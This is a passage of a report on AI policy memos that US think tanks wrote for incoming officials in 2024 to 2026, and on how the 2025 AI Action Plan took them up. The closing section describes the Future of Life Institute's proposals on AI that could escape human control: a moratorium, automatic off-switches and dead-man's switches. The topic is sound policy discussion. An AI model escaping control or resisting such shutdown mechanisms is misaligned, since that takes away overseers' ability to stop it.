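# Ready-Made AI Policy Memos for Incoming US Officials, 2024 to 2026: What Think Tanks Proposed and What Was Taken Up

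## What a ready-made policy memo is and how to tell whether it was taken up

A ready-made policy memo is a short proposal for government action, written by people outside government before any official asks for it and detailed enough for an official to act on at once. One written for the staff of an incoming administration is called a transition memo. Between 2024 and 2026, several American think tanks concerned about the risks of advanced AI wrote ready-made memos for the people who would set US AI policy.

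The practice is older than the AI debate. On 24 September 2020, some six weeks before a presidential election, Sam Rodriques and Adam Marblestone published *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group. They urged "the next administration" to create a new kind of research body, independent of universities and existing laboratories, organised like a start-up and devoted to a single scientific or technical problem. That administration had left office by 23 July 2025, when the White House released its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended actions for federal agencies that has no force of law. The plan included support for focused research organisations. Four FAS staff (Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues, 2025) wrote in *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action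 Plan* that they believed this was the first time the US government had explicitly embraced the model.

### Why outsiders write early

In *How Policy Entrepreneurs Can Seize the Presidential Transition Opportunity*, a guide for people who wanted to influence the government taking office in January 2025, FAS wrote that a president's political capital is usually highest in the first 100 days, and that once a transition team invites ideas, nobody has time to develop new ones. Tom Kalil, who worked in the White House under Presidents Clinton and Obama, recalls in *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment* that many visitors told him their subject was important and deserved more attention. When he asked what they wanted the administration to do, they did not always have a specific answer.

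In a 1984 book on federal policymaking, the political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of why timing matters so much (summarised in *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). He described three separate "streams", rather than a tidy sequence in which officials notice a problem, civil servants work out the options and a leader picks the best. In the first stream, problems compete for attention, which shifts abruptly from one to the next. In the second, specialists slowly develop proposals by circulating papers and revising them after criticism. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet, during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window, but most windows close before anyone has used them.

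Attention shifts faster than anyone can design a policy, so advocates have to design policies in advance. Kingdon wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", and called them policy entrepreneurs. *Bring on the Policy Entrepreneurs* (2024), by Erica Goldman of FAS, quotes a definition that identifies them by their willingness to invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money "in the hope of a future return".

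Their proposals change while they wait. Kingdon thought a proposal survives among specialists if it looks technically feasible, fits their values, has a tolerable cost, is acceptable to the public and has a reasonable chance of support from elected politicians. A proposal may also become attached to a problem it was not written to solve. Rodriques and Marblestone, for example, were writing about science and medicine in general, but by 2025 the president's attention was on AI. The White House justified its interest in "new kinds of scientific organizations", a phrase Michele Hujber quotes from the plan, on the grounds that AI would transform research.

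Kingdon's model explains how a subject reaches the government's agenda better than it explains what happens next. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews later attempts to fix this, including a version by Nicole Herweg and colleagues with two windows, one for joining a problem and a solution into a proposal and another for getting that proposal past vetoes and winning enough votes from the parties. Signé also cites Thomas Birkland's finding that a crisis does not open a window automatically and that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, repeat a complaint from an earlier review of some 300 articles that analysts use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean. Analysts can also label any moment a window after a policy has been adopted. A change of president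 is less open to this problem than most cases because everyone knows the date in advance.

### What goes into a memo

FAS publishes memos of this kind through its Day One Project, which it created before the 2020 election. An earlier version of its *Day One Project* page set the length at two to three pages and under 1,000 words, divided into a challenge, an opportunity and a plan of action. But the same page lists memos from January 2025 as twelve-minute reads, which suggests they ran well over 2,000 words. In its current instructions, *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*, FAS asks authors to name the decision-maker and the specific steps that person would take, and it turns away writing that only raises awareness.

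A complete memo has six parts, and the first is the problem. Lauren Brodsky, who teaches policy writing at Harvard, distinguishes a problem from an issue in her slides, *How to write policy memos* (2022). "The geopolitics of the Arctic are shifting" is an issue. The US government's lack of tools to protect its interests there is a problem, because somebody could fix it. Similarly, an official can't act on the statement that AI "models are becoming more capable" but can act on "no federal office has the staff to test them."

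The action and the agency responsible for it come next, ideally in one sentence. *Effectively Communicating with DC Policymakers*, a guide on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, tells writers to open with exactly what they want, and its model sentence begins "The Department of Energy should establish". Kalil's test for this part is to imagine a laptop that makes any press release you write come true, provided that the release says which organisation takes which action to reach which goal, and that each organisation named is plausibly willing and able.

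Whether an agency can do what a memo proposes is largely a legal question. An agency has only the powers that the Constitution and Congress have given it, so a careful author cites the statute that already permits the action or says that Congress would have to pass one. Kalil mentions a law he worked on that lets every agency sponsor prize competitions of up to $50 million. Someone proposing a prize can cite that law so the agency's lawyers don't have to search for it.

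A complete memo also covers cost and objections. An official needs to know whether the agency can pay for the proposal from money it already has, and the author should have heard from critics before the official does. In *Increasing the "Policy Readiness" of Ideas*, published by FAS, Kalil lists twelve questions that a mature proposal can answer. Several are about opposition: which concerns are legitimate, what the replies are, and whether opponents differ over evidence, ideology or interests. Others are about failure after adoption, such as whether the agency has the capacity to do the work and whether officials could meet a target by gaming the measure. Kalil borrowed the idea of readiness from NASA and the Defense Department, which grade technologies by how close they are to use.

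The most thorough memos also include a draft of the official document. Kalil points out that officials do much of their work by issuing texts. Presidents sign orders, funding agencies publish calls for proposals, and regulators put out draft rules. An outsider who supplies a usable draft removes one reason for delay.

Following Kingdon, the FAS transition guide advises memo writers to have their data, research and implementation plan ready, with contingencies for repositioning the idea if priorities shift. It also advises them to present a proposal in a way that appeals across party lines, such as by describing it as a source of jobs or efficiency. If the idea cannot stand alone, they should look for a bill or report that the government must produce every year, or apply the idea to a subject "where movement is certain in 2025, such as artificial intelligence". These tactics are sensible,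 but they make memos harder to read as evidence, because the stated reason for a proposal may be the one its writers thought would persuade officials rather than their own reason for proposing it.

### What a memo can ask for

The instrument an author chooses determines how quickly the government can act and how long the result is likely to last.

| Instrument | Who acts | How binding it is | How it ends |
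|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Binds federal agencies, within existing law; seldom binds companies directly | Any later president can revoke it |
| Agency guidance | An agency, or the White House budget office for all agencies | Shapes how officials apply the law and spend money; rarely creates new duties for outsiders | The agency withdraws or rewrites it |
| Regulation | An agency, usually after publishing a draft and collecting comments | Has the force of law | Usually needs a second round of rulemaking, a court ruling or an act of Congress |
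| Budget request | The president asks and Congress decides | Binds nobody; no new money flows until Congress appropriates it | Congress ignores or alters it |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Binds agencies, companies and the president | Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |

Memo writers tend to favor the actions at the top of the table, such as executive orders. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship*, a guide for donors, treats it as a myth that policy change requires legislation. A president can issue or revoke an executive order with one signature. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

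The AI Action Plan is weaker than anything in the table because it is a strategy document, and its items bind nobody until an official issues an order, a rule or a contract. AEI's *The AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan as executive-led, with minimal reliance on Congress. That approach was faster but left funding unsettled. Within a week of the plan's release, Stephenson and colleagues warned that it would remain aspirational without funding, staff and clear timelines.

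### Which think tanks count as safety-minded

In this report, a safety-minded think tank is a policy research group that treats severe harm from advanced AI as a main concern, whether or not it also wants faster AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a clear example. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, ARI (2025) argued that AI with advanced biological and cyber capabilities could severely harm national security, and that the government's AI Safety Institute should keep the White House informed of the danger.

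FAS and the Institute for Progress (IFP), whose memos supply much of the material on this subject, fit less well. Both are broad science and innovation groups with several concerns besides AI risk. Manhattan Project scientists helped found FAS in 1945, when it focused on the nuclear arms race, and its staff now also work on climate, wildfire and disaster policy. IFP has published on the cost of nuclear power plants, skilled immigration, environmental permitting and pandemic preparedness, and has estimated what the government's AI testing centre would need to do its job. It is fair to call their work on AI hazards safety-minded. But when one of their other ideas appears in federal policy, as focused research organisations did, that is a success for the think tank and only weak evidence of whether officials share its worries about AI.

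### Three degrees of uptake

"The government adopted our proposal" can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that an official document contains substantially the same action as the proposal. A shared subject is not enough. For example, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has a heading on interpretability, the study of how an AI model's internal workings produce its outputs, and FAS had pressed for interpretability research. But FAS had also asked agencies to favour interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes uses, and the heading alone does not show that the White House accepted that separate proposal. A clearer match is the plan's "procurement toolbox", a resource to help agencies buy AI, which Stephenson and colleagues say "closely mirrors" an FAS recommendation.

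An agency has carried out a proposal once it has produced the rule, programme or funding the proposal describes. The toolbox has reached this stage. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, now offers agencies procurement tools and negotiated access to commercial AI systems, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

A memo is effective when evidence shows that the action it proposed achieved its purpose, and the toolbox does not yet meet that test. Congress's auditors found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, so there is little evidence on whether the government buys AI any better than before. There is better evidence for a change in immigration rules, which Renaissance Philanthropy credits with a 30% rise in the use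 of O-1 visas, which go to people of extraordinary ability. That rise is relevant if the purpose was to get more such people to apply, but the evidence is still thin because the guide gives neither the period nor any estimate of how much applications would have grown anyway.

The Wilson Center found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations, partly implemented 54, and was working on another 9. It could not judge the remaining 33 from the public record. It counted a recommendation as completed if an agency had produced a public administrative output. The implementation record was strongest for recommendations that could be satisfied by issuing a document.

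None of the three degrees shows that a memo was the cause. Several people may have proposed the same thing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* presents the procurement toolbox as an answer to a concern from its author's earlier submission, that government must adopt AI as fast as the private sector does. Pressure can also come from groups more powerful than think tanks. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the plan's proposal to limit federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules resembles both what large companies had asked for and a moratorium already proposed in Congress. Officials may also have been repeating their own earlier policies. Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* judges that the plan mostly consolidates orders the White House had issued since January 2025.

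Skilled authors study what officials already want and shape their proposals to fit, which makes it even harder to tell whether a memo was taken up. Good memos would match later policy fairly often even if no official read them. An official may also take an idea from a memo and change it so much that the policy no longer matches the proposal.

The same caution applies to linking the plan with what agencies did afterwards. The Department of Energy's search for federal land for data centres counts towards the plan's implementation, but the department had already identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, three months before the plan came out.

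## Memos written for the 2024 election and the handover

The Day One Project began in 2019, when FAS set out to collect 100 science and technology proposals for whoever won the 2020 election. FAS gathered them from scientists, engineers and other people outside government, and continued the project after the handover. By the time it announced a second round for the 2024 election, FAS had run 18 "accelerators", courses on turning an idea into a policy proposal. The 183 participants had produced another 132 memos and recommendations.

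FAS launched the second round, Day One 2025, on 20 August 2024, eleven weeks before the election. The first announcement had named four areas: government capacity, emerging technologies and global risk, innovation and competitiveness, and energy and environment. By the launch there were five, according to FAS's *Day One 2025* (2024). The labels on the memos are emerging technology, global risk, government capacity, education and workforce, and environment.

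Anyone could apply by sending a description of up to 350 words. FAS staff reviewed applications as they came in and edited the chosen ideas with their authors in writing. They expected this to take each author 10 to 15 hours over a couple of months. Staff also introduced authors to "idea customers", people who could help put a proposal into practice, so some officials may have seen a memo before the public did.

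The Day One Project later put the total at more than 200 ideas. FAS's *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond* lists 27 memos by 50 authors on technology alone, and warns that the list is not a consensus. Erik (2024), writing on the EntreWorks blog the day before the election, was glad to see someone keep up the tradition, since "policy platforms and detailed agendas seem to no longer matter".

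### What the AI memos were about

FAS's first AI memos for this round were addressed to Congress. In spring 2024 it held an AI Legislation Policy Sprint, and in *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation* it offered $1,500 for each accepted proposal of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 words. Entrants had to propose laws, whereas earlier Day One memos were mostly written for agencies. According to *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024), FAS focused on legislation because a divided Congress had struggled to advance any of the AI bills before it, and FAS thought the subject could not wait.

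FAS published 15 memos from the sprint, three a day from 24 to 28 June, and later put them on the Day One 2025 page. An older version of *Day One 2025* shows that they were still the only AI memos among the page's 30 most recent on 25 October. Another 11 appeared between 17 December 2024 and 13 March 2025, four of them after Donald Trump took office. Three more are on FAS's technology list. That makes at least 29, on a generous count that includes memos in which AI is only part of the reason for the proposal.

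| Subject | Memos | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Schools, teachers and children | 11 | AI training for teachers; checks on software that monitors pupils online |
| Government purchasing, grants and staff | 5 | A guide to buying AI; AI specialists throughout the health department |
| Data and health care | 4 | Standards for sharing health data; shared datasets for the life sciences |
| Research, industry and competition | 4 | A visa for founders of AI companies; robotic laboratories for materials science |
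| Testing, incident reports and warnings | 3 | Legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems |
| Synthetic content | 2 | Research centres for telling real images from fakes |

Only one of the 29 is mainly about severe harm from advanced AI. In it, Jam Kraprayoon, Joe O'Brien and Shaun Lee asked Congress to fund an early warning office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The office would receive reports that an AI model had gained a dangerous ability, sort them by urgency and pass them to the people who could prepare a defence before the news became public.

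Two other memos were written with wider aims but would help with the same problem. One proposes a voluntary hub for reporting AI incidents, and Robusto (2024) describes it as ARI's entry in *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists' AI Legislation Policy Sprint*. In the other, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and Shayne Longpre argued that AI companies deter independent researchers from exposing flaws, and that Congress should give such researchers a legal safe harbour. All three memos came from the June sprint. None of the 11 memos from the months around the inauguration is about catastrophic risk.

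FAS put six memos under the heading "AI Safety" in its technology list, including one on teacher training and one on children's privacy and safety in schools. It therefore used the phrase much more broadly than most people who worry about advanced AI do. Six of the sprint's 15 memos were about education. The open call probably explains part of this mix of topics, because FAS could choose only from what people sent in.

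### One memo, step by step

FAS's *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* came out on 8 January 2025, twelve days before the inauguration. Its author, Clara Langevin, came from within FAS, which had described her as its AI policy specialist in a 2024 statement on AI bills.

Langevin starts with a federal official who has to buy an AI system. That official must follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for government purchases. The official must also deal with two 2024 memoranda from the White House budget office (OMB), the agency's own AI strategy, an annual inventory of AI systems, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a 2020 order from Trump's first term. Agency staff and vendors told Langevin they were unsure when in a purchase they should assess the system's risks and effects.

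Langevin's model for a solution is CPIN, a Brazilian government website that guides officials through buying new technology. An official answers a questionnaire about what the agency needs, and the site recommends a type of contract. It then shows the purchase as a line on a subway map, where each stop is a stage with advice on matters such as risk assessment, talks with vendors and contract wording. Brazil's federal auditors praised the site in 2023. Langevin stresses that it explains existing requirements without adding any.

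The plan of action has three steps:

1. OMB's procurement policy office leads a working group with the General Services Administration (GSA), OSTP (the White House science office) and the council of agencies' chief AI officers. The group maps every rule that affects AI purchases, separates general rules from those of single agencies, and looks for gaps. Where it can, it fills a gap by clarifying an old rule instead of writing a new one.
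2. The group meets agency staff, vendors, academics and civil society organisations to write non-binding guidance for the gaps. Topics include which contract types suit which uses of AI, who is responsible for managing risks, and what the public should be told.
3. The procurement office, GSA and the US Digital Service build the website and keep it current. The Federal Acquisition Institute trains officials to use it.

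Langevin's memo is strong on the problem and on who should act. She also answers an obvious objection, that Brazil's site covers all innovative purchases and hers only AI, by presenting the AI version as a pilot for a broader one. But she does not estimate the cost, although the working group, consultations, training and constant updating would all take staff time. She also cites no law that authorises the project, though this matters less because the website would bind nobody.

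The proposal is about the safe use of AI in government, which is only loosely related to the dangers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). It would make officials more likely to assess risks at the right moment, but it would not improve the assessments themselves. Langevin and other FAS staff later found that the AI Action Plan's procurement toolbox closely matched an FAS recommendation.

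### A series built around one argument

IFP, by contrast, chose the authors for *Compute in America*, which it announced on 10 June 2024 as a three-part series with one continuous argument.

IFP started from the claim that AI has improved mainly because developers use more computing power. It said the leading language models of 2024 used a million times as much computation as GPT-1, released in 2018, and that computation for the most capable AI models had doubled about every six months since 2010. More computation needs larger data centres, and a single AI data centre could already use as much electricity as a city of 100,000 people. Brian Potter's opening piece explains how engineers build these data centres.

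Tim Fist and Arnab Datta then considered future computing clusters that would each need five gigawatts. In a talk also titled *Compute in America*, Datta compared the demand of one such cluster to the output of several large nuclear plants. American companies were looking abroad for that much power. Fist and Datta concluded that the quickest way to keep the clusters in the United States was "behind-the-meter" generation, in which a power plant supplies the data centre directly rather than through the public grid. They added that the investment would achieve little if the new data centres were as easy to break into as the existing ones. Their final piece, *Special Compute Zones*, set out the policies that followed from these conclusions.

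A series like this can go deeper than an open call because the third piece can build on the first two. It is also riskier, because an official who doubts that AI will keep needing more computation has little reason to accept any of the later proposals, whereas someone who dislikes one Day One memo can pick another.

IFP also made security one of its three goals from the start, alongside building at home and developing new energy sources. An official who cared only about growth would therefore find the case for protecting AI models in the same document. This is the clearest pre-election example of an economic proposal that included a safety concern.

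### What other groups prepared for the winner

Some groups wrote their memos before they knew who would win. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, published *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* in July 2024 as part of a set of transition memos. It mainly proposed a regulatory framework for AI security and safety. Agencies would have to write an "AI Assurance Plan" showing what could go wrong with a system and how they would manage it, and update the plan throughout the system's life. A new executive order would require developers to disclose their training data and the foundation models their products are built on.

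MITRE proposed that the White House use its first 100 days to begin directing agencies to adopt the assurance process, and issue the order on disclosure within six months. Within a year, it would secure more money for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. MITRE wanted this research to have safety rules comparable to the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs, but it opposed limits on progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

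After the election, memo writers knew which administration they were addressing. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), whose leaders had earlier worked on a national commission on AI, introduced a series of memos in *Seizing the Tech Future* with the stated aim of winning the AI competition. In January 2025 it issued one of them, the *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, as its *AGI Memo* (2025). The memo proposes several AGI programmes on the scale of the Manhattan Project, including a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, run by a general. The case for it rests on a comparison with China. The United States had better models and almost nine times as much private investment in AI, but in 2022 China generated twice as much electricity, and SCSP considered it better organised.

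SCSP also wanted the National Security Council to prepare options for destroying, disrupting or delaying hostile AGI systems, and it called for mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI developers. In the companion *Memorandum for President Trump on AI Governance*, SCSP asked for minimal regulation, faster permits and a national chief data officer. The two memos are not quite consistent, because an official who followed the governance memo would have trouble imposing the mandatory standards unless AGI development counted as one of the few "highly consequential" uses that SCSP was willing to regulate.

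The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, published *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025) on inauguration day. It contains the most detailed safety demands of any paper for the new president. The "promote" half calls for faster permits for power and data centres, citing Fist and Datta's work for IFP. The "protect" half asks the administration to fund the AI Safety Institute, focus it on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, and set security standards for AI data centres. CNAS also wanted the government to have explicit authority to keep a dangerous model from adversaries when technical safeguards fail, and said establishing it should be a priority for the first 100 days.

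Other groups campaigned for an appointment or for pending bills. The Washington Times (2024) reported nine days after the election that ARI was collecting signatures for Elon Musk to become Trump's special adviser on AI. Satya Thallam of ARI said nobody was better placed than Musk to help the administration with AI. In *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End*, the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group, described a letter it had organised in which twelve organisations asked Congress to pass AI bills that had already cleared committee. A larger coalition of 60 companies, non-profits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into law by the end of 2024. Congress did not do so, according to DC Journal's *AI and the Incoming Administration*.

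Software industry groups also wrote to Trump's transition team. TechNet (2024), a technology trade group, sent an AI policy "roadmap" to David Sacks, Trump's incoming AI adviser, on 18 December. SIIA, another trade group, asked the team for light regulation, clearer voluntary testing and no export controls on AI models or cloud computing. Its testing request is compatible with what ARI and CNAS wanted from the AI Safety Institute, but its position on exports conflicts with SCSP's call for strict controls on AGI source code and training data.

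### A British version

Britain voted in July 2024, four months before the United States. In *Crowdsourcing project will turn brainwaves into realistic proposals*, Garayo Willemyns and Lawrence explained that they had modelled their UK Day One Project on the FAS original, with money from British philanthropists and an online form open to anyone. They aimed to influence the next ministers rather than the party manifestos, which they expected to be largely settled already. One contributor, Professor Finkelstein, said the civil service was critically short of scientists and engineers and wanted it to have more. City, University of London's *Bringing science and tech talent to government* quotes his view that this needed organisation and will more than money.

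The winning party, Labour, needed less persuading on AI safety. Its manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to *The new UK government's stance on AI safety*, a LessWrong post, a finished bill was rumoured, but the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out the new government's legislative plans, did not include one. Two years later Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, was still asking Labour to keep its promise, so a manifesto commitment from a sympathetic party was evidently not enough to get the rules enacted.

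### What the revocation of Biden's order changed

American memo writers had to address an election winner whose party had pledged to repeal Biden's AI order. The Republican platform called the order "dangerous", as Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) noted a week before the election. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025.

Few of the memos depended directly on that order. Langevin's came closest. Her proposed website would explain the order and the OMB memoranda that followed from it, among other rules, though she allowed for "forthcoming memos from the new administration". MITRE assumed a president who wanted to regulate AI, but did not explicitly rely on the order. CNAS built on two other Biden measures from January 2025, an order opening federal land to data centres and a rule on chip exports. The sprint memos asked for new laws, so the revocation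 did not affect their legal basis. SCSP had written for Trump from the start.

The immediate damage was also smaller than the headlines suggested. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* reviewed the order's products one by one. Finished documents, such as a guide to the risks of generative AI, were likely to survive. The AI Safety Institute was also likely to survive, at least for a while, because the Commerce Department had created it under its own long-standing powers. A pilot programme that gave researchers access to computing power could probably continue with its existing projects.

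The unfinished rules were much more vulnerable. One would have required companies to report their plans for training frontier models and their safety test results. Another would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training large models. The Biden administration had proposed both, and Trump froze all pending rules. Some Republicans in Congress already objected to the first because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to steer industry for national defence.

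Within weeks, government websites that Langevin's memo linked to began to go offline, and in February FAS added a note apologising for the dead links. Trump also gave OMB's director 60 days to revise the guidance on government use of AI. The new guidance, which PubKGroup's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* summarises, told agencies to buy American-made AI where possible and set out the stages of a purchase in detail. Langevin's proposal was still relevant, since officials who had just learned one set of rules now had to learn another.

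The safety-minded groups' plans were vulnerable where they relied on the AI Safety Institute. Congress had not put the institute into law, so the new commerce secretary could change or close it. CNAS wanted to give it more work, and Marilyn Zhang, in an FAS memo of 13 February, asked it to write guidance on tracing AI-generated text. Ties to Biden's policy had also become a liability. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had written to the head of the RAND Corporation about its part in drafting Biden's AI order, and in the same letter attacked what he called "woke AI 'safety' standards".

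Authors quickly adjusted their language for the new administration. On 30 January FAS published a memo in which Dan Bateyko asked agencies to attach safeguards to grants that pay for AI. FAS's summary opens with the chance to "spot wasteful spending" before mentioning public trust and protection from unchecked AI decisions. The government's own advisers on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee made a similar adjustment, voting on 28 January for a report to the administration whose first cross-cutting priority was American competitiveness and innovation, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). CNAS had less to change, and in *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy*, a February article for *Time*, Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri (2025) again began with regulatory bottlenecks and energy.

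By late April, Axios' *Trump's first 100 days of tech and AI policy* (2025) said that the days of putting safety and human rights first in AI policy were "long gone". But in the same week that he revoked Biden's order, Trump had also created a new opening for outside proposals by telling his technology advisers to write an AI action plan.

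## The February 2025 request for advice and what think tanks sent in

Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025 in Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days, until 22 July, to write it. The plan had to serve a policy of American "global AI dominance", which was meant to promote national security, economic competitiveness and human flourishing.

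This policy window was unusually convenient for anyone with a memo ready, because they knew when it would close, which officials would write the plan and which goals those officials had to meet.

### How the request worked

On 6 February, OSTP, the White House science office, asked the public for ideas through a Federal Register notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Anyone could reply by email or post until the end of 15 March. Officials later called this a "seven-week span" in the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025), but people had just over five weeks from the day the notice appeared. Each person or organisation could send one response of up to 15 pages, in 12-point type or larger.

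OSTP listed about twenty possible subjects. Several matter to people who worry about advanced AI, including risks, safety standards, export controls and ways to explain and check what models produce. OSTP encouraged respondents to suggest "concrete AI policy actions" but promised only to take their comments "into consideration". An agency does not have to answer comments on a request for information, whereas it normally has to answer significant objections to a proposed regulation before it issues the final rule.

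Every response also had to state that the government could reuse its contents "without attribution". Officials could therefore copy a paragraph from a submission into the plan without naming its author. That suits a think tank that wants officials to use its work, but it makes influence hard to trace. A group that the plan does not credit may still have influenced it. Similar phrasing is weak evidence of that influence, because many respondents borrowed their phrases from the executive order.

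The limits on length and number also affected what groups sent. Fifteen pages is several times the length of a standard Day One memo, but an organisation with twenty ideas had to fit them all into one document. The larger submissions therefore read like annotated lists, with links to longer papers for the details.

Some people concerned about AI safety doubted that replying was worthwhile. *Request for Information for a New US AI Action Plan* (2025), a post on the LessWrong forum, warned that the administration might be less receptive to safety advice because it wanted to reduce oversight. The post still recommended replying, since it took little effort and had a small chance of a large benefit. It suggested presenting safety "in ways that would resonate with the current administration's priorities".

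### What 10,068 responses contained

In April, NITRD, the federal computing research office that collected the responses, posted 10,068 of them after removing duplicates and replies that did not address the request. Until then, outsiders had to rely on what respondents chose to publish or share. Lima-Strong (2025) summarised this material for Tech Policy Press in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*.

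Within about a week of the release, the Institute for Progress (IFP) had put the responses into a searchable database. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that individuals sent 9,313 of the responses, or about 93%. Around 95% of these were about AI and copyright, and many dealt with the effect on artists. IFP judged over 90% to be very short, negative and without a policy idea, and about 40% were anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym.

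IFP then separated out 721 submissions from organisations, which it considered the most likely to contain substantive ideas. It used AI to extract each recommendation and found 4,784, an average of between six and seven per organisation. It grouped them into 20 topics and gave every recommendation at least one topic label. The most common topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. IFP published counts for eight topics close to its own interests:

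| Topic | Recommendations | Share of the 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open-source AI | 156 | 3% |

Roughly one recommendation in eight fell under "evidence of risks", which covers requests for testing, incident reporting and research into how models work. Most of the 194 recommendations on export controls were to strengthen the controls or make them more effective. About 12% of all recommendations were addressed to the Commerce Department, which houses both the export control agency and the AI Safety Institute.

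Think tanks focused more than other organisations on security and export controls. Companies developing frontier models focused on infrastructure, deregulation and engagement abroad, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Submissions varied considerably within each group, as a comparison by Just Security, an online law and policy journal, shows. OpenAI and Google both wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and Google opposed any duty to disclose trade secrets. But Anthropic asked the government to test models for national security risks and to tighten export controls, much as the safety-minded think tanks did. The think tanks were also divided. The Center for Data Innovation argued that the existing "whack-a-mole" approach to export controls was hurting American firms without slowing China much.

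IFP's counts are a useful but rough guide to the subject. IFP says little in its article about how the AI extracted the recommendations, and it gives no error rate or comparison with human readers. The totals would change if the software split one proposal into two or missed a demand buried in legal prose. Subtracting the individuals from the total leaves 755 responses, 34 more than IFP's 721 organisations, and that difference needs explaining. The number of security recommendations is also exactly 721, which may be a coincidence. The topic counts overlap because one recommendation could carry several labels.

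The counts also don't measure support. A group that listed 26 ideas added far more to the totals than a group that argued for only one. The same idea could also enter the totals twice. ARI had written the memo on AI incident reporting for FAS's 2024 legislative sprint, and in March 2025 both FAS and ARI recommended a voluntary reporting system. The 721 also left out serious letters from individuals, such as Davis (2025), which asked for mandatory reporting of frontier training runs.

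IFP had also sent in its own submission, whose main subjects included infrastructure, security and export controls. IFP chose which topics to describe in detail. Its interest in these subjects is a reason to check the categories, which anyone can do using the public database.

### The two main submissions

The Institute for Progress (2025) covers six areas in its 14-page response: data centres and their energy supply, open-source AI, ambitious research projects, government testing of models for national security, foreign talent, and export controls. It makes 12 headed recommendations, some with long lists of steps. IFP makes the case for each area before saying what the government should do, and usually names the agency responsible. On data centres, it also cites the sections of energy, environmental and defence law that officials could use. The data centre section condenses *Compute in America*,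 a series IFP had begun nine months earlier.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing American AI Leadership* is broader and gives each idea less space. It contains 22 recommendations under four headings:

- **Innovation** has five recommendations, on subjects such as research into explaining AI systems and shared scientific datasets.
- **Adoption** also has five, including government purchasing and training for teachers.
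- **Secure and trustworthy AI** has eight, of which three concern privacy and five concern security and safety.
- **Existing institutions** has four, including support for the AI Safety Institute.

FAS drew on Day One 2025 and the legislative sprint, and 16 of its 22 recommendations link to a full memo. Some of the memos had been written for Congress, so FAS changed their proposals into steps the administration could take without new legislation. For example, the sprint memo on protecting independent AI researchers had asked for a law. FAS instead suggested that the White House budget office could require similar protection in government contracts, and that the Justice Department could clarify that good-faith testing does not break computer crime law.

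As in 2024, IFP made a connected argument and FAS offered separate ideas, though an official would often have to follow a link to learn how to carry out one of FAS's ideas.

### What groups more focused on severe risk asked for

Other respondents were more single-minded about severe harm from AI, but they differed widely on whether companies should face new legal duties.

The most demanding submission came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose 2023 open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) proposed a moratorium on developing AI that could escape human control, including systems able to improve or copy themselves. Every advanced system would need an off-switch that halts it automatically when it behaves dangerously, and only a human could reverse the shutdown. The most capable systems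 would also need a dead-man's switch. Large clusters of advanced chips would work only while their owners kept renewing a licence. The paper also proposed banning AI capable of superhuman persuasion.

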